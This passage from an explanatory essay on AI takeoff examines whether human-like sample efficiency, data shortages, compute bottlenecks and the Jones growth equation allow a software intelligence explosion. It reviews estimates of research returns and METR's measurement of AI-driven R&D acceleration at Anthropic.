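Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison, in which an algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then gets 30 hours of driving practice. He argues that no known general algorithm would learn to drive this way. *Dissolving* attributes part of the difficulty to the computer in the car, since Tesla's has room for only about 32 billion weights, but agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. So people probably do learn better than machines, though nobody knows how much of the factor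 of 100,000 this explains.

### Experiments with a fixed amount of text

Developers had little reason to use text efficiently while unused text was plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when text is scarce but compute is not. They limited their models to 200 million tokens, which is by coincidence about as many as a person encounters by adulthood.

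As in Chai and Xiong's experiments, extra passes and larger models eventually made predictions worse, because the models fitted accidental details of the text. The researchers countered this with weight decay, which pulls each weight towards zero unless the data keep pushing it away. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. The researchers also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so their errors partly cancel.

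Together, these changes did as well as the ordinary method would with 5.17 times as much text. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, but a single model of ordinary size, distilled from eight, still kept 83% of the gain from averaging. In a separate test, the team gave models with general training further training on mathematics. Averaged models did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, which the team describes as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency.

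Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, used 100 million tokens and a model with 1.8 billion weights. Their method works in cycles:

1. Raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, so that the model moves away from its current solution.
2. Lower the rate until the model settles into a new solution, and save a snapshot.
3. Train the next snapshot partly on the text and partly on the predictions of the previous snapshot.
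4. At the end, combine the snapshots, giving most weight to those that help predict text kept out of training.

After 960 passes through the text in total, the combined snapshots predicted new text as well as a standard model would with 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of questions about science and everyday physics, the average improvement in data efficiency was 16-fold. Learning from an earlier snapshot is less likely to cause model collapse than it might seem, because the original text stays in the mixture and each snapshot passes on its probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than a single sampled word.

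These data savings take a lot of compute. The 960 passes process 96 billion tokens, about 74 times as many as a single pass through 1.29 billion. The finished system also takes a lot of compute to use, because every snapshot has to run for each prediction. In a version with 256 passes, the best combination had 128 snapshots. *Dissolving* predicts that this trade of compute for data will become common as researchers use up the easy improvements.

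A 12.9-fold saving covers about one of the five or six orders of magnitude. The 100 million tokens are about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard, yet even the best version of q0 answered only 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25%. Kim's team predicts that savings like theirs will persist with larger collections, but the prediction extrapolates from experiments far smaller than a leading training run.

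The gains from different methods may not multiply. *Dissolving* describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from artificial grids, which contain no language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats this kind of preliminary training and the averaging of many models as competing uses for spare compute.

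Sample efficiency has improved more clearly in game-playing systems. EfficientZero V2 learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan its moves. According to *Dissolving*, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a 2021 estimate that the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning systems doubled every 5 to 18 months. At that pace, a 100,000-fold improvement would take 7 to 25 years. There is no comparable record for language models, and Davidson himself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of their training has improved.

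### Learning from the prompt

Language models already learn quickly from text in their prompt. If a user pastes in the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, a model can often use the tool correctly after one reading. *Dissolving* argues that this resembles a child learning the word "zebra". The child already knows about animals, horses and stripes, so one example is enough.

Learning from a prompt depends on earlier training, and the model loses what it learned when the material leaves the prompt. It may also be only one of several skills. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* asks whether learning to drive, finding the rule in a puzzle and settling into a new job are the same ability, and doubts the common claim that models learn efficiently from their prompts. Davidson considers prompt learning a promising route to human-like efficiency, but thinks it would have to work over much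 longer periods. He also expects that a model would need to store what it learns as internal representations instead of words.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Published rates of algorithmic progress can make a breakthrough in sample efficiency look closer than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. A training program that did half as many calculations per token would count as one of these halvings, even if it needed just as much text.

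The estimates also combine improvements in algorithms with improvements in data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes both in its definition of software progress. If a developer removes spam from a training set and the next model needs half the compute to perform as well, that counts as software progress, just as a better model design would.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that separated the effect of better data from that of better training methods. The researchers trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, switching from the oldest data to the newest reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while switching to the newest methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

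Those savings overlap. Multiplying them gives 44, but the researchers' estimate for changing both at once is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. The models they tested were also much smaller than the leading ones, and the leading models might benefit more from new methods and less from careful filtering. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that past progress shows algorithms learning ever more from the same text. Much of the improvement in data came from selecting better web pages, and a developer can do only so much of that with a fixed collection.

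*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for more tests that isolate data in this way. For the public-data route, the most useful test would hold the text fixed, as Kim's and Mandal's teams did, and measure how much each year's new methods gain from it.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson does not expect today's algorithms to be efficient enough. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he argues that AI systems will find better ones. His starting point is the stage at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He then expects four steps:

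1. The AI systems improve AI software rapidly inside a data centre.
2. They find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does.
3. The method also works on jobs outside the data centre.
4. A few months of recorded work provide enough data to learn most of those jobs.

Research in the first step does not need a growing supply of text, because researchers can reuse the same collection in every experiment. For the second step, Davidson cites human brains as evidence, since they already learn this efficiently. AI systems could search for new training methods, improve prompt learning, generate practice data from a few real examples, or look for a design unlike any in use.

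In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought guesses that when AI first automates AI research, its training will be two to six orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's lifetime of learning, and that training four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning may be possible. These guesses concern compute rather than data. The paper also suggests that the brain may waste computation, because it has far more synapses than its few decades of experience can train well. An algorithm that copied the brain's data-efficient learning might therefore use more compute than necessary, which would be a serious drawback if the number of chips were fixed.

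For the last step, Davidson imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras. In four months, each group would produce more than 300 years of experience. Firms might refuse to share such valuable records, but he thinks AI companies could offer each firm exclusive use of a system trained on its data. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

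### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Everything after the second step depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's algorithm can train a network for either game. Davidson therefore thinks the well-known failures of trained networks on unfamiliar tasks are weak evidence about whether a learning method would transfer.

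He is right to separate the two, but AlphaZero shows transfer only between similar games, all of them board games with exact rules and no hidden information. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's comparison with self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop because safety and practical constraints slow each round of learning.

Researchers developed the transformer design for language, and it now also handles images, sound and robot control. This is good evidence that a design can suit very different kinds of data, but not that it learns quickly from all of them. As *The data black hole* points out, millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks.

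Human evolution is Davidson's best example. Natural selection shaped the brain for hunting and living in groups, and people later used it for algebra and string theory. The example covers both variety and efficiency, but it is a single case, and people designed writing, mathematics and most jobs to suit the minds they already had. Brains also evolved in the real world, where they faced an enormous range of problems. Davidson replies that evolution did not select for this kind of transfer, whereas AI companies could test for it and discard methods that fail.

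An algorithm can run on every task in a family and still be efficient on only some of them. EfficientZero V2 beat people at many Atari games but scored 100 in Private Eye, where the human score is about 70,000. Private Eye requires long exploration before any reward arrives.

### Reed's objections

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would follow quickly. He argues that sample efficiency can't make up for missing data, in AI research or in most other work. The web has plenty of advice about negotiating, for example, but few records of what each side knew and did at every stage. He compares learning from such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is his main exception, because the text is the work itself.

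This objection is weaker if a system can learn on the job as quickly as a person. It would have no examples on its first day but might have enough after a few months. Davidson's plan allows for that delay.

Reed's doubts about finding the algorithm are harder to answer. Researchers need test problems to choose between learning methods, and a method might do better on the available tests without getting better at real work. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the programming solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test built from real software projects. Tests could be even less reliable in subjects that AI researchers understand less well than programming.

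Davidson suggests developing a method on some tasks and testing it on very different ones. If a method developed on mathematics and code also succeeded on a complicated online game, specialist accounting software and an old government computer system, it would probably work on many other digital jobs. The test is less convincing for work that depends on how people will respond. Reed argues that nobody can simulate a market accurately from inside a data centre, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers it to them.

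Reed also expects data to slow the automation of AI research. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, gathering enough material would take months, and the first attempt to learn from it would fail. He thinks delays like this would lengthen a takeoff by several years. Because the example is about chipmaking, it is less relevant to a loop that improves only software. Reed also suspects that automated researchers would be worst at inventing new paradigms, which applies directly to software.

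Davidson partly agrees. He writes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. He is more confident about what happens afterwards, and would be surprised if data problems made the software explosion take more than twice as long. The two therefore disagree most about whether a data centre contains enough varied problems to identify a good general learner. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that experts' forecasts depend on different assumptions about how AI research works. New evidence may fit several of them, so it may not settle the disagreement soon.

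### Which has to come first?

Davidson expects the software explosion to produce human-like sample efficiency, but the explosion might need it in order to start. A reader of Forethought's article argued that researchers rely on taste to choose experiments, and that in a fast-moving field they have to keep learning that taste from a few recent results. *You can't skip exploration* says that people gain research taste by doing research in a particular field, and that it goes out of date especially fast in AI.

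Suppose researchers have run only 20 experiments with a new design that makes most earlier experience irrelevant. People might learn enough from those 20 to choose the next one well. An AI that needs 20,000 examples would have to guess, or run so many experiments that it lost its speed advantage. A commenter on *Dissolving* expects that without a breakthrough in sample efficiency, AI will learn deep skills too slowly to cause a quick takeoff.

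Davidson replies that AI could reach parity with human researchers while remaining worse at some parts of the job. People would keep doing the parts for which data are scarce. If no people were involved, AI systems would compensate with constant checking, extra computation and their strengths in other parts of the job. That makes parity possible, but it doesn't show that AI can keep up once its own discoveries have changed the field.

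However, the search for sample efficiency may be unusually easy to automate. Mandal's team worked on a public challenge that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and scores each method by how well it predicts new text. An AI that is bad at judging which ideas are promising could still try thousands and keep those that improve the score. In a related contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents. Methods from such contests can matter at full scale, as with Muon, a way of adjusting weights that first succeeded in the speed contest and later helped train Kimi K2.

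Blind search works best for improvements that show up in small, cheap experiments. If human-like learning requires an unfamiliar design that does worse until several parts work together, judgment about which ideas to pursue would matter more. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes companies already trying to build systems that learn from little experience. If they succeed before AI automates research, the new method won't depend on that automation and could be applied to stored text immediately.

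### The paradigm tax

As described earlier, when an AI invents a method, there is no large body of human writing about it to learn from. Davidson calls this handicap the "paradigm tax". Because of it, an AI that matches people at current research might fall behind them again after its own discoveries.

For a model that needs many examples, a few papers about the new method would not replace that mass of writing. The AI would have to generate explanations, programs and worked problems that use the method in many different ways. If it also invented a new programming language, it would need material for that, and practice tasks based on the old language would become less useful. A company could avoid this extra work by keeping to familiar methods, but it might then miss the best ones.

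AI's disadvantage with new ideas depends on its sample efficiency, so improving sample efficiency could solve both problems. A system that could learn a new idea from one paper would have little disadvantage left. Even before then, thousands of copies of an AI could start practising a technique invented last week at once and pool what they learn, while no person would have years of experience with it.

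*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* comes close to testing how large the tax is. It takes 19 improvements from the contest, in which entrants compete to train a small model quickly. An AI agent receives the program behind the previous record and has to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints that range from an outline of the code to a description like one in a research paper. But the ideas may have been in the model's training data, as METR warns about the contest. The agent could then succeed because much has already been written about those ideas, which would not be true of a new method.

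A better test would compare improvements published before the model's training data end with equally difficult ones published afterwards, using descriptions of the same length. If an agent reproduced 60% of the older improvements, the tax would be small if it also reproduced 55% of the newer ones, and large if it reproduced only 15%. Researchers could then train the model on more and more AI-written examples until its score recovered, to measure how much text and compute that would take. They should also ask the agent to improve on each new method, because copying a technique takes less understanding than finding the next one.

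AI companies could run a version of this test now. They keep many of their training methods secret, so their models' training data contains little or nothing about those methods. If a model is much less useful for work on a secret method than on a published one of similar difficulty, the tax already affects its developer.

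## Self-improvement when hardware is held fixed

A better learning method would contribute most to a takeoff if the AI systems trained with it found the next method sooner. Most forecasts of a takeoff driven by software alone adapt an equation that economists use to model research, in which each discovery changes how hard the next one is to make. The forecasts vary widely because nobody has measured the equation's inputs well.

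### The growth equation

The equation comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a company's software gets out of a given amount of compute. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers can make only once.

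With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth slows as A rises. Suppose AI systems then take over all the research. The amount of labour becomes

L = CA

where C is the compute that runs the AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A shows that, with C constant, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also uses the letter r, but for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is called p here to avoid confusion. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ/β is.

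If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers work on the next improvement, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.52. Ideas have also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 1.32. The growth rate is therefore 1.15 times what it was, and the next doubling takes about 13% less time.

Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 doublings of software efficiency, when the software is about 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. Together, these doublings take about seven times as long as the first one, or a little over two and a half years if the first takes 4.5 months. In the first year, the time per doubling falls only from 4.5 months to 3.4, so the acceleration would be hard to notice.

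If β were 0.7 instead, r would be about 0.86 and each doubling would take 7% longer than the last. The acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so r alone is not enough to predict the pace. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is still 1.5, but reaching a tenfold pace takes 33 doublings instead of 17.

Because the equation has no term for data, it implies that a company could improve its software as fast as it liked by adding AI researchers, even without new data.

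### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research labour. If research labour grows steadily, Jones's equation implies that efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this approach to three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

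The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for the third subfield is 0.38 to 2.71, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that slows down after automation. Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate for computer chess, which is 0.83.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each subfield. That count can easily grow at a different rate from the actual research effort. If efficiency doubles every year while the number of authors grows by 40% a year, r is about 2.1. But if researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the actual effort doubled every year, r is only 1.

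The output measure is also imperfect. Existing estimates use the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, but L = CA requires the compute needed to run one. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training gives a company a more capable model rather than more copies of it. To use the estimates, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to this gain in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

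A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly during the years that supplied the data. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer, which helps large training runs far more than small ones, and only a factor of about 2.6 didn't depend on scale. If hardware had stayed fixed, developers might have seen much less progress from the same ideas, which would have made r lower.

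Better data probably raise the estimates too, because the estimates count the gains from selecting better web pages as software progress, even though developers can't keep repeating those gains.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining, not those from later training or from the tools that surround a model. A more capable AI might also be worth more than any number of weaker ones, which would make each gain in capability more valuable than the equation allows.

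Chan and colleagues used the averages from the three subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to estimate how fast progress would accelerate. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas Ord and Tadepalli both take 1 as the upper limit. If λ is lowered to 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes about 23 months.

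### The first speed-up and the limits

Those calculations start from today's pace, so they leave out the jump in labour when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. An AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day, so that would match the work of 20 million researchers if AI systems as good as human experts needed no more computing power than present ones. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

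A company going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would have 10,000 times the labour. Progress would immediately become about 250 times as fast if λ is 0.6, but only about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.3. Estimates of λ come from fields where the workforce grew gradually, so they are a poor guide to such a large change. Some problems also have to be solved in steps, and extra researchers can't help with one step until the previous one is finished.

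Forethought's simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes this first speed-up, which Davidson and Tom Houlden let range from a factor of 2 to 32. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2 based on computer vision. They assume software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and they lower r as software approaches them. The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

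The 60% is a probability of fast progress, which can happen without acceleration. Suppose automation makes software progress eight times as fast and r is then 0.86, so that every doubling takes 7% longer than the one before. At the old pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, eight doublings take three years. The automated company would complete them in about six months, even though its progress would be slowing the whole time.

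The distance to the limits matters more when acceleration builds slowly. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress requires five orders of magnitude of improvement. Even the shortest distance in Forethought's range allows for that much. But five orders of magnitude are enough only if r stays at 1.5, and in the simulation r would have fallen a long way by then. The simulation has no separate limit for data. Davidson explains why he expects AI systems to overcome a data shortage in a later article on data bottlenecks, but the simulation doesn't include those reasons.

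### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

AI systems that do research need compute both to think of ideas and to test them. If a company can run only 100 tests a week, increasing the number of ideas from 1,000 a week to a million helps only to the extent that the ideas are better or the company gets better at choosing which ones to test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace compute. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If companies respond to such a price change by using much more compute per researcher, labour and compute are probably good substitutes.

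The elasticity of substitution measures how easily compute and research labour can replace each other. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies use 2% more compute per researcher. If the elasticity is above 1, extra AI labour can keep driving progress on fixed hardware, and whether progress accelerates depends on λ and β, as before. If it is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits progress. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have produced one without AI.

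The elasticity was 2.58 in Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counts the total compute available for research. Their second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. Those experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, because the leading models grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity in this second model was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and means that labour can hardly replace experiments.

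The difference depends on whether useful experiments have to grow as software improves. Suppose a company uses a third as much compute on research as on training its main model, and can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of that training run. It can run about 333 of them. Now suppose its AI researchers double the efficiency of its software ten times, a 1,024-fold gain. If experiments of the original size are still informative, the company can run about 340,000 on the same chips. But the main training run also achieves 1,024 times as much. If experiments must stay at a thousandth of that, each one grows by the same factor and the company can still run only about 333.

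Better extrapolation would help in the second case. An AI that could predict the results of a full training run from experiments a ten-thousandth of its size could run 3,333 of them. To keep accelerating, it would have to keep finding ways to learn from experiments that were even smaller relative to the full run. Some discoveries do carry over from small models. The Muon optimizer, for example, went from a small speed contest to use in training Kimi K2. The transformer is a less encouraging example because researchers who tested it only on small models would have seen little of its advantage.

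Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong value would not affect the elasticities, but if it changed over time, the assumption could badly distort them, especially in the second model.

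Even the more optimistic result depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. When they used another method, the first model's elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as similar, but by their own condition, an elasticity below 1 means compute would become a bottleneck.

Neither model includes data as an input. Whitfill and Wu divide research inputs into compute and labour, so any effect that larger or better datasets had on progress between 2014 and 2024 is counted as part of the general productivity of the algorithms.

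### Why the length of a round matters

In the growth equation, every gain in efficiency immediately provides more labour for the next. When p is above 1, software efficiency therefore becomes infinite on a particular date. With p at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, this happens after just under three years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes it would happen, and most expect the equation to fail before then.

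He shows that the infinity disappears in most cases once the equation includes the generation time, which is how long each round takes. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation times add up to a finite total over infinitely many rounds and A grows without limit over those rounds.

If the rounds of self-improvement take one month, then half a month, then a quarter, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two months. If they take one month, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, they still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. In that case, even larger gains in each round can't add up to infinity by any given date, because only finitely many rounds finish before then and each gain is finite.

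Growth can still be faster than exponential even if the generation time doesn't shrink. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The average time per doubling falls from three months in the first round to three weeks in the fourth. After a year, the software is 1,024 times as efficient as it was at the start, and if the pattern continues for another year, it is about 69 billion times as efficient as at the start. Ord's theorem rules out an infinite result, but not changes that people would experience as sudden.

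Three-month training runs make the length of a round a practical problem. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the equation implies more than one doubling every three months after the third doubling, and nearly seven every three months by the time progress is ten times as fast. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, each new model at that point would need to be about 100 times as efficient as the last.

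Fine-tuning avoids some of the delay, and a faster way of running a finished model can take effect the same day. A more efficient training method can also shorten the run itself, but a company can't get the full benefit of both a shorter run and a better model. If it halves the compute needed for a three-month run, it can train the same model in six weeks or a better one in three months.

Ord thinks the quickest kinds of improvement, on their own, would soon run out. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But he expects the gains from a better scaffold to run out if the model never changes. He thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

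He therefore finds a different path plausible, in which growth accelerates as AI takes over more of the research and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a very fast exponential, and it later levels off as the software approaches its limits. This path may still worry people concerned about speed, because if automation made progress ten times as fast and then never accelerated again, they would face a decade of AI development every year.

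### Efficiency and capability

Replacing L with CA also assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

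If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370-fold, since people can then concentrate on the remaining tenth. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same amount of AI labour has to be spread across them.

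Acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli calculates a separate version of r for each. For efficiency, he divides its growth by the growth in research staff and gets 1.07. For capability, he gets 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete and on how working time is split between short and long tasks. The efficiency figure is barely above the threshold for acceleration, while the capability figure is well above it.

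Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and in 49% of the draws both values were above 1. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the growth of efficiency. Tadepalli's preferred source, the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, would give 1.36 by itself. The part of training efficiency that doesn't depend on scale would give 0.10. His 1.07 comes from pooling four such estimates, so one good measurement from inside an AI company could change it substantially.

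The model also leaves out several things that could change the result. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck would be an additional obstacle. On the other hand, it counts an AI with better research judgement than any person only as an efficient worker on one task, though the AI's choices might improve everything else the company did. The model also has no input for data. If AI couldn't learn a task for lack of examples, this could be reflected only as slower growth in capability, and the estimate of that growth is based mainly on software tasks, where examples are plentiful.

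### How strong is the loop today?

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition that also applies while people still do much of it. They multiply r by how much a gain in software efficiency raises AI capability and by how much a gain in capability raises research effort. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more compute or more people.

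They set r at about 1 because software efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. About 15% more efficiency raises a model's score by one point. That gain also makes new ideas harder to find, so with r at 1, keeping up the same percentage growth takes about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

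Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. This means doubling the software's efficiency now raises research effort by about 50%, compared with 100% under full automation. They also find the figure has been rising.

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but reaches a much more sceptical result. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. On Naam's estimate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by only about 7% to 15%.

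The size of the gap depends on the estimated effect of capability on research, which is the least certain part of the model. Besides the engineers' reports, Cunningham and colleagues describe a method based on spending. Older evidence suggests that one extra point on the index is worth as much as running roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of the research budget spent on running AI gives the effect on research as a whole. If that share is a tenth, a point adds 1.5% to 3%, which is five to ten times below the threshold and matches Naam's range.

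Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and it is changing quickly. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company spent half of its research budget on running AI, the same method would give 7.5% to 15%, with the top of that range roughly at the threshold. Naam's estimate may be reasonable for a period when people did most of the work, but it is of little use for a company that has automated nearly all of it.

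The result is just as sensitive to r, and two defensible ways of measuring r put the present loop on opposite sides of the threshold. With the 9% figure, the loop would sustain itself if r were above about 1.7, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. That doesn't mean an explosion has begun, because they compared efficiency with the number of authors, while Cunningham's team also counted compute as a research input.

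In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Naam also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Ord points out that a measurement covers only the range of software efficiency that companies have reached so far, and the loop could become stronger or weaker beyond it. A value above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration would last.

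### Adding data to the models

Unusually, Cunningham and colleagues include data in their equations, as one of the inputs that determine capability. A data shortage would weaken the link between better algorithms and better AI. They also cite the opposing view in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, that most new algorithms get more out of a given amount of data, so software progress would relieve the shortage by itself. However, they leave data out when they put numbers into the model, because they found hardly any figures on what companies spend on it.

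The omission may not matter much for ordinary web text, since the largest models have little left to gain from more of it. A lack of examples of particular kinds of work could be a much tighter limit.

Cunningham and colleagues' model of "growth spurts" shows how such a limit could stop an acceleration. Suppose that developing a certain skill costs $50 million in computation and $50 million in collecting examples from workplaces. If AI researchers make the computation 1,000 times cheaper but can't reduce the cost of collecting examples, the total falls by only about half, from $100 million to just over $50 million. Further savings on computation would make almost no difference until the AI found a way to learn from fewer examples.

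Some other data problems would act more gradually. If the paradigm tax grew as software improved, it would have the same effect as a larger β. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, acceleration would stop if the tax grew by about 15% with each doubling of efficiency. The same calculation applies if good training problems become harder to make or answers become harder to check.

The loop could also accelerate in some subjects and not in others. AI research mainly needs skills for improving algorithms, and many of those skills can be checked automatically. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and show that they can accelerate while the broader abilities that most work requires do not. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited compute would make present systems excel where nothing can reliably score their answers. A company might then have software that improved faster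 every month and an AI far better than people at mathematics and programming, while the AI's skill at negotiating or running a laboratory grew only as fast as people could collect examples.

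## What has been measured inside AI companies

Outsiders who estimate how much AI speeds up AI research have had to guess at company budgets and count the names on papers. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, got to look at Anthropic's own records. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

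### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

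The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham's team used a rough conversion for the original index, in which five extra points correspond to a doubling of software efficiency. Under that conversion, if the index rises twice as fast, efficiency doubles in about half the time, which counts as acceleration in the strict sense.

In METR's main analysis, scores after October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fit the data about equally well.

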